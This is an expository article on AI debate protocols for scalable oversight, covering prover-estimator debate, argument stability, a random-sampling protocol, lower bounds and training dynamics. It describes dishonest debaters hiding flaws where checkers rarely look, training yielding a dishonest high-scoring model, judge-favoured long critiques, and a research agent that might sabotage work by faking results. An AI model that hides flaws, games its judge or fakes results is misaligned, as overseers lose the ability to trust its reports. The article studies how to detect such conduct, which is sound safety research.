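Bob's estimate of 40 per cent for the main claim is off by 0.6, and next he has to give estimates for the five findings. If those estimates are truthful, the draw in step 4 always makes the main claim true, and Alice, who said "too low", earns 0.6/64, twice what Bob saved. To stay consistent with his 40 per cent, he has to be wrong about the findings as well. Because ρ is 2, at least one of those estimates must then be off by 0.3 or more, and Alice picks that finding.

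Bob faces the same choice in the next round. His error is now 0.3, but the stakes have doubled to 1/32, so he loses 0.3/32, again 0.6/64, if he tells the truth. If he keeps lying, his error can halve each round while the stakes double. At the bottom he is still off by at least 0.6/64 about a basic statement, and the human judge deducts the full amount. Wherever Bob stops lying, he loses at least 0.6/64, though the lie saved him only 0.6/128. He does best by giving the true answer, 100 per cent, at the start, which leaves Alice with exactly 1/128.

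Alice has to do some calculation to play this strategy, because Bob's estimates may be conditional on one another and she needs the overall probability of each finding to pick the one where he is furthest off. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, includes the question of whether a better proof could require less accuracy from her.

### Why a lying prover earns nothing extra

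Now suppose that, in the version of the report where all supports must be true, exactly one of the 15,625 basic statements is false and neither debater can tell which. The main claim is therefore false. Bob gives it 0 per cent, so Alice earns nothing from the first draw. He says that exactly one of the five findings is false and that each is equally likely to be false. These estimates are consistent with his first one, so she earns nothing from the check either.

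Alice picks a finding that Bob has given a probability of 80 per cent, and she could say that this is too low. Four times in five the finding is true and his estimate is 0.2 too low, and once in five it is false and his estimate is 0.8 too high, so her average gain is zero. After six rounds, Bob gives the basic statement a probability of 15,624/15,625. Alice almost always gains a tiny amount from the human judgement, but once in 15,625 debates she loses nearly a whole point, so her average gain is still zero. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have had to guess where the flaw was, but here he only has to state his uncertainty accurately.

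In this example, Bob can work out sensible probabilities by symmetry, but the general proof has to cover every way Alice might split a claim, including into subclaims that neither debater understands. Even if Bob doesn't know whether any of the subclaims are true, his probabilities only need to be indistinguishable from the truth by Alice, meaning that no small program that consults her can exploit the difference.

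The proof constructs such a Bob gradually. At first he treats all combinations of answers as equally likely. If some test that uses Alice's judgement can tell his probabilities from the true answers, Bob adjusts them to do better on that test. This repeats until no such test has an advantage greater than a small number δ. The method is online gradient descent, and its known convergence rate implies that the number of adjustments grows with 1/δ² but doesn't depend on how many tests there are. The finished Bob is therefore a program of limited size.

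Nobody could run this construction in practice, because every adjustment uses the true answers, which take exponential time to find. The theorem proves that a suitable estimator exists, but not that anyone can find it. AISI suspects that exponential time is necessary in general and asks for natural assumptions under which a fast method exists. Developers would have to rely on ordinary training instead, and an early attempt with a language model of about a billion parameters failed to produce truthful debaters (Guan and Hou 2026, *When Debate Fails*).

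### True arguments that pay almost nothing

Only the completeness half of the theorem assumes stability. If Alice's argument is unstable, the protocol still doesn't reward her for lying, but it may not reward her for honesty either.

If every statement in the all-must-hold report is true and the stakes are still those that suit ρ = 2, Bob can behave as he did before. He gives the main claim a probability of 0 per cent, says that each finding fails with probability one fifth, and continues in this way to the bottom. His numbers are consistent in every round, so an honest Alice earns nothing until a person confirms the last statement. Her entire payoff is then Bob's error on that statement, which is 1/15,625 instead of 1/128.

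A lying Alice would have earned zero, so honesty is still slightly better in principle. But the guarantee for ρ = 2 and ε = 0.05 lets η, the allowance for Bob's imperfections, be as large as 0.05/128, or 1/2,560, about six times the honest payoff. An honest Alice with an unstable argument is therefore practically indistinguishable from an Alice who is hiding a flaw. The designer could raise the stakes by a factor of five each round to match the real ρ, but honesty would then be worth only 1/78,125 of a point.

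This is why Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as a requirement for usefulness and not for safety. A developer can watch Alice's average payoff during training. If it stays near zero, she is either lying or unable to support her answers with stable arguments, and the developer shouldn't trust her either way. If she instead averages at least 90 per cent of 1/128 against the theorem's Bob, and η is 0.05/128, at least 85 per cent of her answers must be right.

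We can infer from Alice's high score that her answers are correct only if Bob is a strong estimator. If training produces a poor one, Alice can score highly by exploiting his mistakes, whether or not her answers are correct. The protocol's safety therefore depends on the half of the theorem that requires a strong Bob, and the proof offers no practical way to find one.

It is also unclear what Alice says when no stable argument is available. AISI notes that the theorems guarantee nothing for problems without a perfect answer, so the debate could output anything. It suggests looking for a formal definition of honesty weaker than correctness, so that a debate could at least return the model's best guess.

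### The computing bill for the estimator

The proof bounds the size of Bob's circuit by a constant times n · q · 2^(3q) · d²/η², where n is the length of the question and q is the number of subclaims per claim. Each gate of the circuit may be a call to Alice. The factor 2^(3q) arises because Bob keeps a table with an entry for every combination of answers, or 32 entries for five subclaims. The factor d² comes from dividing the allowance η over the rounds.

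For the report, q is 5, d is 6 and ρ is 2. Theorem 6.2 sets η to ε/ρᵈ⁺¹, which for ε = 0.05 is about 0.0004. Leaving out n and the constants, the bound is

5 × 32,768 × 36 / 0.00039² ≈ 3.9 × 10¹³.

Working through a circuit of this size once would take about 1,200 years at a thousand calls a second. The report contains only 15,625 basic statements, so Bob would need far less computation to predict the human judgement on each of them. Raising the share of right answers from 75 to 99 per cent requires lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.002, which makes the bound 625 times larger.

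The table shows how the result depends on the report's margin, with q = 5, d = 6 and ε = 0.05 throughout.

| The report's structure | ρ | Honest payoff | Bound on Bob's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, all five supports agree | 5/3 | 1/36 | 3.0 × 10¹² |
| Majority rule, four of five agree | 2 | 1/128 | 3.9 × 10¹³ |
| Majority rule, three of five agree | 3 | 1/2,187 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| All five supports must be true | 5 | 1/78,125 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

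Larger arguments do not necessarily favor the protocol over exhaustive checking, even though it was meant for arguments too large to write out. η has to shrink as the tree gets deeper, and the bound contains 1/η², so the bound grows roughly like ρ²ᵈ, while the number of basic statements grows like qᵈ. For deep trees, the bound beats exhaustive checking only if ρ² is below q. With ρ = 2 and q = 5, this condition just holds (4 is less than 5), but the bound drops below the number of statements only at 131 levels, when the report has about 4 × 10⁹¹ statements. For the 60-level report, the bound is about 10⁴⁸, compared with 10⁴² statements, and honesty is worth less than 10⁻¹⁸ of a point.

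A different factor, 2^(3q), limits wide splits. The 60 drug trials have ρ = 4, and 16 is well below 60, but if Alice presented all 60 in one step, 2^(3q) alone would be about 10⁵⁴. She would have to arrange them in smaller groups, which adds levels and changes the stability of the argument.

These figures are calculated from an upper bound, so a real estimator may need less. In the example with one hidden flaw, Bob found perfect probabilities with no effort. AISI asks whether researchers can remove some of the factors or prove that they are necessary, and whether a protocol could work when the estimator has less computing power relative to the prover. Until someone answers these questions, the theorem supports the protocol's design, but an assessor can't use it to show that an estimator that is practical to run would be good enough.

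### Finding stable arguments

Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that independent evidence can make an argument stable, because a majority vote over several pieces of evidence for each basic judgement tolerates a few errors. John von Neumann used the same idea to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Their 2025 proof used the earlier definition of stability, under which errors could shrink. Under the corrected definition, a majority vote over many pieces of evidence that all agree has a ρ just below 2, so redundancy slows the growth of errors but doesn't stop it.

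Someone also has to know that the evidence is independent. If ten papers on a teaching method all use data from the same school district, one fault in the data undermines all ten. A vote over the papers would look stable but give a wrong answer with confidence. Asking people to judge each paper separately can't reveal this, because the problem lies in how the papers are connected. AISI asks whether a debate could also settle questions about independence, and in which subjects to expect independent evidence.

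Even a well-supported argument usually has a few steps without backup, and according to AISI, most practical computations have at least one. Before anyone collects evidence on the teaching method, for example, someone has to decide what counts as an improvement in exam results, and a bad choice undermines everything that depends on it. The theorems assume that everyone, including the estimator, knows these steps, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Its researchers expect accidental mistakes in these steps to do less damage than deliberate ones, so preventing deliberate mistakes might require less stability, but nobody has yet formalised this.

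For some questions, it's unclear what independent evidence would look like. In the discussion of the protocol, Jacob Pfau suggested a test in which the debaters can see a textbook's proof of theorem X, the judge can't, and the question is whether the proof uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater may offer a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater then has to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural, and five reasons for that may all come from the same sense of mathematical taste.

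In the original 2018 proposal, Bob could also answer an argument with a counterargument. Here he can only lower his probabilities, and the judge never hears why. AISI lists restoring counterarguments and cross-examination as an open problem.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the title's reference to avoiding obfuscation a bit misleading.

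Her reason was that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this without also rejecting long honest arguments that a single wrong step would invalidate. Prover-estimator debate doesn't help with such arguments because they aren't stable, and they include many of the honest arguments from Barnes and Christiano's physics debates.

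Barnes thought the problem might still be manageable if obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters can usually support what they know with a compact and stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as translation by a model that learned a language without parallel texts.

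Alternatively, a protocol might detect whether the debaters could find a flaw if there was one, though prover-estimator debate doesn't attempt this. Mathematicians who check a proof of a primality test understand its lemmas, so they would quickly notice a false one. Nobody has a comparable understanding of which interval contains a factor of RSA-2048. If a judge could recognise this difference, debaters could use long and unstable arguments whenever they understood them well enough to find any flaws.

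Irving agreed with her and added that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. His team hoped to run more debates with people and to build datasets that test for it. Barnes wanted such experiments to ask whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability. She argued that testing for a statistically significant improvement over some baseline takes so many examples that each one has to be cheap and shallow. Pfau was less convinced by her objection. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realised that they threaten only completeness, and that the result should be significant news to them.

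Barnes understood the 2025 definition of stability to require that the error in a claim be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims, which excludes any argument where errors accumulate. The corrected definition admits such arguments with a larger ρ, but the honest payoff then shrinks to the tiny values in the lower rows of the table. In her view, stability and compactness trade off against each other, and what matters is how quickly a debate produces evidence about who is lying.

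A later result supports her main point and the 2020 conclusion that debate can be trusted only where random challenges would find the flaws. Li and colleagues showed that a simpler protocol, in which Bob picks subclaims at random with suitable probabilities, handles exactly the same stable problems as prover-estimator debate. Bob doesn't have to estimate whether any subclaim is true, so these problems don't require the computationally demanding estimator.

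## Testing how sensitive an argument is to error

In the protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, Bob looks only at how Alice's answers combine. He can object that her argument depends too heavily on a few of them. If he doesn't object, he picks one at random and the debate continues on it.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and the claim counts as true if at least 50 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26 per cent) of finding a paper that doesn't support the claim. For other rules, the right odds for picking each item are less obvious, and Bob has to calculate them.

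### Two ways to measure the same thing

A set of subclaims is sensitive if changing Alice's answers to all of them at once would change the verdict on the main claim. For example, if the main claim is accepted when a majority of its five subclaims are true, and Alice says all five are true, then every set of three subclaims is sensitive and no set of two is.

Query complexity has several measures built on such sets, and *Exact Quantum Algorithms for Composed Boolean Functions* (2026) sets out how each extends the one before. Sensitivity counts the single subclaims that can flip the verdict alone, and here there are none. Block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive sets that don't overlap. That is one here, because two sets of three don't fit into five subclaims. Fractional block sensitivity lets the sets overlap but gives each a weight, and the weights of all the sets that contain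 a given subclaim may add up to at most 1. In symbols, with a weight w_B for each sensitive set B:

- maximise the sum of all w_B,
- subject to w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, the sum of w_B over the sets B that contain i being at most 1.

Five subclaims can form ten different sets of three, and each subclaim belongs to six of them. If every set gets a weight of 1/6, the weights of the sets containing any one subclaim add up to 1, and the weights of all ten sets add up to 10/6, or 5/3.

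This is a linear program, and every linear program has a twin, called its dual. Here the dual puts weights on the subclaims instead of the sets:

- minimise the sum of all t_i,
- subject to t_i ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive set B, the sum of t_i over the subclaims in B being at least 1.

A weight of 1/3 on each of the five subclaims gives every set of three a weight of 1, and the total is again 5/3. The two programs always have the same optimum, so getting 5/3 in both proves that it is the optimum. Bob divides each subclaim's weight by the total to get the probabilities for his random pick.

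The weights are uneven when some subclaims matter more than others. Suppose a finding holds only if its outcome measure is sound and at least two of four trials support it, and Alice claims that the measure is sound and all four trials support the finding. The finding fails if the measure is unsound or if any three trials don't support it. The best weights are 1 for the measure and 1/3 for each trial, 7/3 in total, so Bob picks the measure with probability 3/7 and each trial with probability 1/7. His chance of picking a false subclaim is 3/7 whether Alice lies about the measure or about three trials, so she gains nothing by switching between them.

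### Why this number equals ρ

In prover-estimator debate, ρ limits how far small errors in the subclaims' probabilities can shift the verdict, and it equals the fractional block sensitivity. A dishonest Bob may misstate each subclaim's probability by at most ε, and he chooses how likely each set of subclaims is to fail together. For each subclaim, the probabilities of the sets that contain it can add up to at most ε. The chance of a wrong verdict is the total probability of the sensitive sets. Dividing all these quantities by ε gives the first linear program, so the largest possible shift in the verdict is ε times the fractional block sensitivity. The earlier example, in which findings fail three at a time, is the solution for ε = 10 per cent. Each of the ten sets has a probability of one sixtieth, so the main claim fails with probability one sixth.

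Brown-Cohen and colleagues added this equivalence to their paper in the July 2026 revision. They credit Lijie Chen, Li and Xun with finding and fixing the error in the 2025 theorem. The three then wrote the new protocol with Brown-Cohen.

### A round of the new protocol

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule that combines subclaims, such as the majority rule, and on a limit ρ. Alice states her answer to the main question. Each round then has three steps:

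1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true. When the rule is applied to these answers, it has to give the answer she is defending, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity at the answers she gave. If it is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim with the probabilities from the dual. The debate continues on that subclaim, with Alice defending what she said about it.

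After d rounds a person judges the remaining statement, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

Bob can support an objection in step 2 by listing sensitive sets whose weights total more than ρ, and the judge can add up the weights to check. If Alice claims that exactly 50 of 99 papers support her, Bob lists each of those 50 papers as its own set with a weight of 1.

The calculation uses Alice's stated answers because Bob may not know which are true. It is short when a claim is split into only a few subclaims, since five subclaims have just 31 non-empty subsets. For an arbitrary rule over 60 subclaims, Bob would have to consider about 10¹⁸ subsets, but if the rule only counts votes, he can get the weights from one division.

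### Why Bob catches a lie at least once in ρᵈ debates

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, but her split has passed both checks. Then at least one of her answers to the subclaims must be wrong, because the rule would have produced the correct answer if they were all correct.

The set of all subclaims that she answered wrongly is sensitive by definition, because correcting them all at once changes the verdict from her false one to the true one. Every sensitive set has a dual weight of at least 1, and the total weight of all subclaims is at most ρ. Bob therefore draws a subclaim from this set with probability at least 1/ρ.

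If it does, Alice is again defending a wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies to the next round. After d rounds, the chance that she is still wrong, or has already lost by failing a check, is at least 1/ρᵈ. If she is still wrong, the person who judges the last statement rules against her.

This proof doesn't depend on how Alice chooses her lies or how much computing power she has. It still holds if she adapts to everything that has happened so far, because the 1/ρ bound applies in each round whatever came before it. Obfuscation doesn't help her either, since Bob never tries to find the flaw.

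### The report on teaching methods

The table applies the bound to the report's six levels. A single debate usually misses a lie, so the judge runs many with fresh random draws and rejects Alice's answer if she loses any of them. Each debate ends with one five-minute human judgement.

| What Alice says at every split | ρ | Chance of catching a lie in one debate, at least about | Debates for 99 per cent confidence | Human time |
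|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, five of five true | 5/3 | 1 in 21 | 97 | 8 hours |
| Majority rule, four of five true | 2 | 1 in 64 | 293 | 24 hours |
| Majority rule, three of five true | 3 | 1 in 729 | 3,355 | 280 hours |
| All five must be true | 5 | 1 in 15,625 | About 72,000 | 6,000 hours |

Judging all 15,625 statements takes 1,300 hours, which is less time than the repeated debates need for the all-must-hold report. Repeated debates are also a poor choice in the third row. Under the majority rule, Alice could name three true supports for each claim at every level, 729 basic statements in total, and a person could check them all in 61 hours and be certain. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates*, a 2016 paper on these measures, relates the two approaches by describing such a complete set of checks as a hitting set and the dual as its fractional version. In the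 first two rows the random debates do save work, but at ρ = 2 the saving disappears if the judge wants a one-in-a-million chance of error, which takes 878 debates.

Alice's choice of row depends on the limit, ρ, that the designer sets. A liar will use the thinnest margin that passes, so if ρ is 3, the guarantee is 1 in 729 even if most honest reports have five true supports out of five. A lower limit can make an honest Alice lose. Suppose ρ is 2, and every split in a true report has five true supports except one at the lowest level, which has three. Each debate reaches that split with probability 1/3,125, so over 293 debates the honest Alice has about a 9 per cent chance of reaching it and losing.

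Deeper arguments are more sensitive to error because ρ multiplies at every level. In the 60-level report, if Alice claims that all five supports are true at every split, Bob might catch a lie only once in 20 trillion debates. He is much more likely to catch one in a flatter argument. If the teaching report had 125 findings with 125 supports each, it would still rest on 15,625 statements. Suppose a majority decides at both levels and Alice claims each time that 100 of the 125 are true. To lie, she must then give at least 38 false answers among those 100, so ρ is about 2.6. Bob catches her in at least one debate out of seven, and 30 debates give 99 per cent confidence. Alice has to state 250 answers per debate instead of 30, but that is probably worthwhile if an AI system states the answers and a person judges them.

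### What changes compared with prover-estimator debate

The reward for honesty in prover-estimator debate shrinks at about the same rate as the catch probability here. But the new guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, because the probability is taken only over Bob's random draws.

Li and colleagues also prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every debate, whatever Bob does. Bob's sampling catches a lie at the stated rate against any Alice, whereas the good estimator in the earlier protocol had to be built for a particular Alice. "Dominant" is slightly too strong for Bob, because if he knows where the flaw is, he would do better in a single debate by challenging it directly than by sampling at random, though the difference becomes negligible with enough repeats.

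The condition about stable arguments matters more. Suppose ρ is 2 and a claim is true because exactly three of its five supports are true. If Alice says three are true, she loses at once. If she says four are true, she passes the check, and Bob draws the false one only a quarter of the time. So when the honest evidence is thin, she does better in a single debate by overstating it. She could even defend a false answer to the main question and win up to 63 debates out of 64. Repeating the debate corrects the verdict, because she then loses almost every time, but it doesn't make the honest answer win. A designer would want to let her decline to answer, or score her on the whole batch of debates.

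A short program could now do Bob's job, at least when the rule is written as a formula. Nobody has to find an estimator whose size bound runs to 10¹³, or to trust that a second AI system will try to win. But the protocol ignores whatever Bob knows, so a code reviewer who suspects one function would waste most debates on others. The designer could let Bob choose freely in some debates and draw at random in the rest, with the guarantee coming from the random ones.

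Alice's job is as hard as before, since she must still be able to answer any subclaim that could come up.

The rule also has to give the right verdict for every split it accepts, and people have to be able to verify this easily. Li and colleagues allow the rule to reject splits that are correct but hard to verify. Alice then loses and will learn to offer clearer ones.

The single-prover spot check by Liyan Chen, Kalai and Xi is closely related. Their robustness condition corresponds to giving every answer the same weight, while the dual can concentrate weight on the answers that matter most.

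### The lower bound

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. They let Bob be honest and merge him with the judge into a single checker, who sees the whole tree of subclaims, may talk to Alice as long as it likes, and can put m basic statements to O. If every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that errs with probability at most δ needs

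m ≥ (1 − 2δ) ρᵈ.

To be right 99 per cent of the time on the report with four true supports out of five at every split, a checker needs at least 63 judgements. The protocol uses 293, so there is some room for improvement, but no design can reduce the number to five. For a true report in which every support must hold, the minimum is 15,313 of the 15,625 judgements.

The proof shows that a lie can be hidden in statements the checker rarely examines. When a checker works on a true report, it looks at each basic statement with some probability, and these probabilities add up to at most m. The optimal weights from the first linear program give a way to draw sensitive sets at random so that no statement is drawn often. The checker is therefore unlikely, on average, to look inside the set drawn, and for at least one set the probability is no higher than this average. For the tree as a whole, there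 is a sensitive set that the checker looks into with probability at most m/ρᵈ.

The rest of the argument works like the earlier attack on a single verifier with one changed answer. Changing exactly the statements in that set makes the main claim false, but Alice behaves as before and the checker accepts almost as often.

The result for a single split extends to the whole tree level by level. At the top, the checker gives some sensitive set of findings at most 1/ρ of its attention. Within each of those findings, it gives some sensitive set of supports at most 1/ρ of the attention that finding receives, and so on down the tree. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) had already studied how such measures multiply when one function is plugged into another, in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, and Li and colleagues note that this theory gives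 the same ρᵈ.

This bound limits the combined effort of Bob and the judge, but it allows most of that effort to come from the AI side. The count m includes Bob's queries, and if Bob can predict human judgement with little compute, he may make thousands of them, as he does in doubly-efficient debate.

It also assumes that the basic statements are all different and that the answer to one reveals nothing about the others. If every branch of the argument ended in the same statement, one answer would settle everything. Real judgements fall between these extremes. The proof also gives Alice unlimited ability to keep up her pretence. Li and colleagues suggest that a future protocol might exploit her computational limits, perhaps by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems she can. They think it implausible that anyone could fully open the black box of human judgement, but a weaker assumption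 about its structure might be enough.

### Which arguments pass the test

Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence tend to pass this test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say small values of ρ are realistic in empirical science and legal arguments, because many uncertain pieces of evidence support the conclusion together. They make a similar case for software tests. A reviewer who doubts each test on its own may still believe that a program usually behaves as intended if enough reliable tests agree.

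An argument in which every step is necessary fails if any step is wrong. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example. Security claims are usually similar. The claim "no input lets an attacker take over this server" covers every input, and an attacker needs only one exception.

The opposite claim, that an all-must-hold claim is false, is easy to defend because Alice only has to name one false support. Her verdict depends only on that answer, so the fractional block sensitivity is 1. Bob picks the support she named, she names one false support below it, and six rounds later a person checks the statement her case depends on. A lie is then certain to lose the first debate. Alice can therefore report a security hole and prove it with little work, but she can't report that there are none.

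She could try to get around this by changing the argument. Suppose she supports "this server has no security hole" with five independent reviews that found nothing, and a majority decides. Now ρ is 5/3, and she passes. But five competent reviewers can all miss the same hole, so the majority rule doesn't always give the right verdict, and the theorem no longer applies. The reviews support a weaker claim, that a hole would be hard to find. When an argument about the absence of something has a comfortable ρ, an assessor should check whether the split still answers the original question.

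Most real arguments combine steps where every support must hold with steps that can tolerate an error, and the number of debates needed depends on how often a necessary support occurs. The proof multiplies the values of ρ level by level, so ρ can differ between levels. If five levels of the report have four true supports out of five and the sixth needs every support to hold, Bob's chance is 1 in 160 (2⁵ × 5), and the judge needs 735 debates for 99 per cent confidence. That is about two and a half times as many as if the sixth level were like the others. If every split instead has one essential support and four trials, as in the outcome-measure example, ρ is 7/3 at every level, Bob's chance is 1 in 161, and the judge needs 741 debates for the same confidence.

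### Leaving the fragile steps to a proof checker

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and using debate for the fuzzier ones. They call it an optimistic hope that all relevant problems fall into one of these two groups.

A proof checker suits fragile arguments because it examines every step instead of a sample. It also works regardless of who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify.

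In the mixed example, a verified step also helps the rest of the debate. If Lean could confirm the essential support at every split, Bob would need to sample only the four trials. These alone have ρ = 4/3, and the number of debates needed for 99 per cent confidence falls from 741 to 24.

Until recently, the suggestion would have been of little practical use because experts took years to write such proofs. That had changed by late 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days that September, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In October, staff at the company Axiom directed dozens of AI agents to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing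 the Enormous Theorem* (2026), this took 24 days and 43.1 million lines. A formal version of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry with about 7,500 pages, followed in November.

The classification of finite simple groups also shows why sampling is the wrong way to check proofs. After decades of expert reading, the agents and their supervisors still found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed repair. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report an issue in a published argument for one major component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they had to prove another way. Their Lean version has about two million declarations, so if only one were bad, a judge who checked a declaration at random would find it about once in two million attempts.

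Proof checking has also been applied to some security claims. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that also uncovered bugs missed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the properties cover only 239 test entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. A proof that a library can't crash under those conditions doesn't show that it won't leak a password, which someone would have to write down as a separate property before a machine could check it.

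In the report on teaching methods, a proof checker could take over the statistical calculations and the majority votes. It couldn't confirm that the outcome measure was sensible, and essential steps of that kind worsen ρ the most.

The research agent that Li and colleagues use as their motivating example is a harder case. Its overseers want to know whether the conclusions in the agent's paper are right, and many independent pieces of evidence may support those. They also want to know that the agent never broke an unstated rule, such as the one against searching for surprising subgroup results. This second claim covers every decision the agent made, so a single breach makes it false. Whether a decision was a breach is a matter of human judgement that nobody can state in Lean, so the claim belongs to neither of the two groups. A developer who needs assurance on it needs either a full written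 record that the opponent can check line by line or an opponent who can tell where the breach is.

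## Will training produce the debaters the theorems describe?

Training has to produce an opponent who can find such a breach, and the theorems don't cover that step. They compare strategies, which are complete rules for what to say in every possible debate. A developer instead has a neural network, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights so that moves that earned a high reward become more likely. The developer stops training when the scores level off or the money runs out. No one chooses the resulting strategy or can determine it by inspecting the weights.

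The "honest Alice" of a theorem is one strategy among many that a network could learn. For the theorem to apply to a trained network, four conditions have to hold:

- The debaters can carry out the honest strategies, and neither is much stronger than the other.
- Winning is the only thing that earns them a reward.
- During training, they try the honest strategies often enough for the reward to strengthen them.
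- Training ends close to the kind of equilibrium the theorem assumes.

### One model in two roles

The usual way to get two equally able debaters is to use one model for both. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve maths problems as Alice and criticise the solutions as Bob. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model assigns the rewards.

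The game was uneven even with shared weights. In early runs the judge favoured longer critiques, so Bob's grew until he won on almost every problem. The team restored the balance by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

A model can also be better at one role than the other. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked a model to prove a theorem and assess its own proof in the same answer. It tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. This matters because Bob has to know something the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate without training helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

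Even a debater that knows the answer may struggle to learn how to convince a judge of it. Kenton's team froze Alice and trained Bob separately, using the true answers. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The team suspects that the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

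These difficulties matter for doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate. In Li and colleagues' protocol, a short program can play Bob, so only Alice's ability is in question.

The condition about rewards looks easier to meet. Kenton and colleagues gave Alice a share of the judge's votes and Bob the rest, so neither could gain by helping the other. One version of Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and another told him to attack. After training, he attacked and nitpicked under both prompts because that was what was rewarded. The team also tried telling Alice to give wrong answers. She obeyed at first, but later ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. They call this a mild test. An aim acquired in earlier training might be harder to remove than one given in a prompt.

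### Why the kind of equilibrium matters

A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does, so Alice can learn it against any opponent, even a weak or outdated one. Honesty is a dominant strategy in Li and colleagues' protocol if a stable argument is available. The developer can train Alice alone, against random draws from a fixed distribution. But the training signal may be faint. In the report on teaching methods with ρ = 2, a lying Alice might play 64 debates on average before she loses one.

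Prover-estimator debate relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits first and Bob responds. An invented game shows what difference this makes. Alice can argue honestly and earn 0.6 points, or she can lie and hide a flaw in the first or second half of her argument. Bob checks one half. If Alice lies, she earns nothing when Bob checks the flawed half and 1 point when he checks the other. Bob loses whatever she gains.

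Suppose Bob always checks the first half. Alice scores higher by hiding flaws in the second half than by being honest, so training pushes her to do that. Bob then learns to check the second half, and she moves her flaws to the first. If both learn at the same speed, this can go on forever. If the developer stops training while Alice's flaws are in the half Bob isn't checking, the resulting Alice is dishonest but has a high score.

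Now suppose that before each update to Alice, Bob trains until he has found his best reply. If she usually hides her flaws in one half, he has learned to check that half before she is rewarded. If she chooses a half at random, he catches half of her lies and she averages 0.5 points. Honesty earns 0.6, so she learns to be honest.

Bob's training can't stop at that point. While Alice is honest, he scores the same whichever half he checks, so he may drift back to always checking the first. Lying would then raise Alice's score again until Bob adapts.

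The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires Alice, the prover, to commit to a strategy before Bob, the estimator. An honest Alice earns her payoff whatever Bob does, so she can safely commit first, but the proof can construct a good Bob only once her strategy is fixed. They therefore advise developers to update the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that Alice learns only from debates with a Bob whose strategy is close to the best reply to hers.

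Training also has to get very close to this equilibrium. The theorem about error rates allows each side to fall short of its best payoff by less than ε/ρᵈ⁺¹, which for the report with ρ = 2 and ε = 0.05 is 1/2,560 of a point. Measuring a payoff that precisely takes many debates. If Bob typically gives the basic statements a probability of 90 per cent, and those probabilities are accurate, the last judgement alone gives Alice's payoff a standard deviation of 0.3 across debates. Bringing the standard error of her average payoff down to 1/2,560 would then take about 590,000 debates. Those debates would measure only how well the current strategies do, but the theorem also requires that no untried strategy does noticeably better.

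### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* to find out which pieces are missing. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. The agent runs in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre.

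The plan is to train the agent by debate until it is honest, which here means that its answers are correct. In the version UK AISI posted online, a sound debate protocol, good human input and proof that the model has explored enough would together ensure that training rewards the right behaviour. Keeping the agent behaving that way during use is a separate problem, which the team proposes to handle by continuing to train it.

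The sketch has four main claims. A theorem helps with some of them more than others.

| Claim | What theory contributes | What evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Training has come close to a global equilibrium of the debate game | Suitable debaters of limited size exist | Training found them |
| At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in only a small share of cases | Debate gives nearly the same answers as a full examination of every argument | A full examination would give true answers |
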